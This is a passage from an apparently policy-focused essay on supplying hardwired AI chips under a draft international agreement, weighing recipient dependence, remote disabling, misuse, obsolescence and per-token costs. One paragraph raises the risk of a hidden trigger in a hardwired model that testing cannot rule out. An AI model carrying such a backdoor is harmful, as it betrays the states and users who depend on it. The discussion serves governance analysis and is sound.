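A recipient would depend on its supplier for every new model, and stockpiling spare cards would help only with breakdowns. But hardwired chips create less day-to-day dependence than the alternatives. A supplier can cut off an online service at any time. The draft agreement also lets its governing council disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance, a power that the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version of the article does not mention. A hardwired chip without a license lock would keep working through a political dispute. The supplier would have to give up the control that licenses provide, so the two sides would need to bargain over the lock.

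The recipient might also resent getting second-rate technology while the supplier keeps its GPUs. The supplier's best response is to offer something in addition to the chips, such as online access to a stronger model for the tasks that need one. Harack and colleagues think most states could not build their own AI data centers for several years, so their realistic alternative may be no local capacity. That argument will not persuade a country that already has thousands of GPUs.

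Concerns about hidden behavior are harder to address, because the recipient can't alter the chip if it finds something wrong. Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem in nuclear security. When the United States considered sharing technology to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, Pakistan's government worried that the technology might let the Americans stop it from using them, and no method available at the time could show whether that was true. For AI chips, the supplier could use a model with public weights, let the recipient choose the samples and accept tests by a third country. Even then, nobody could rule out a hidden trigger in the model. A cautious recipient would keep the chips out of its military and its most sensitive offices.

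### The supplier's objections

The supplier would worry most about misuse, especially because it could not correct a dangerous model after delivery. A less capable model would reduce the danger but also make the chips less attractive, so the supplier would have to decide how much usefulness to give up.

Hardwired models would become obsolete more slowly if limits on training delayed better models, but those limits might not be enough. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, which is why it would restrict research as well as training. If those restrictions worked, a hardwired model could stay useful for years.

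The cost per token depends mainly on how much the cards are used. By Li's estimates, 100,000 cards would cost $19 million to $40 million. If their owners used them 1% of the time, the cards would generate about 540 trillion tokens a year, which B200s running at full load could produce for less than $3 million. A supplier could get the same output from 1,000 hardwired cards running all day in shared regional centers. Inspectors would have fewer cards to count, but remote schools and clinics would need a network connection to use them.
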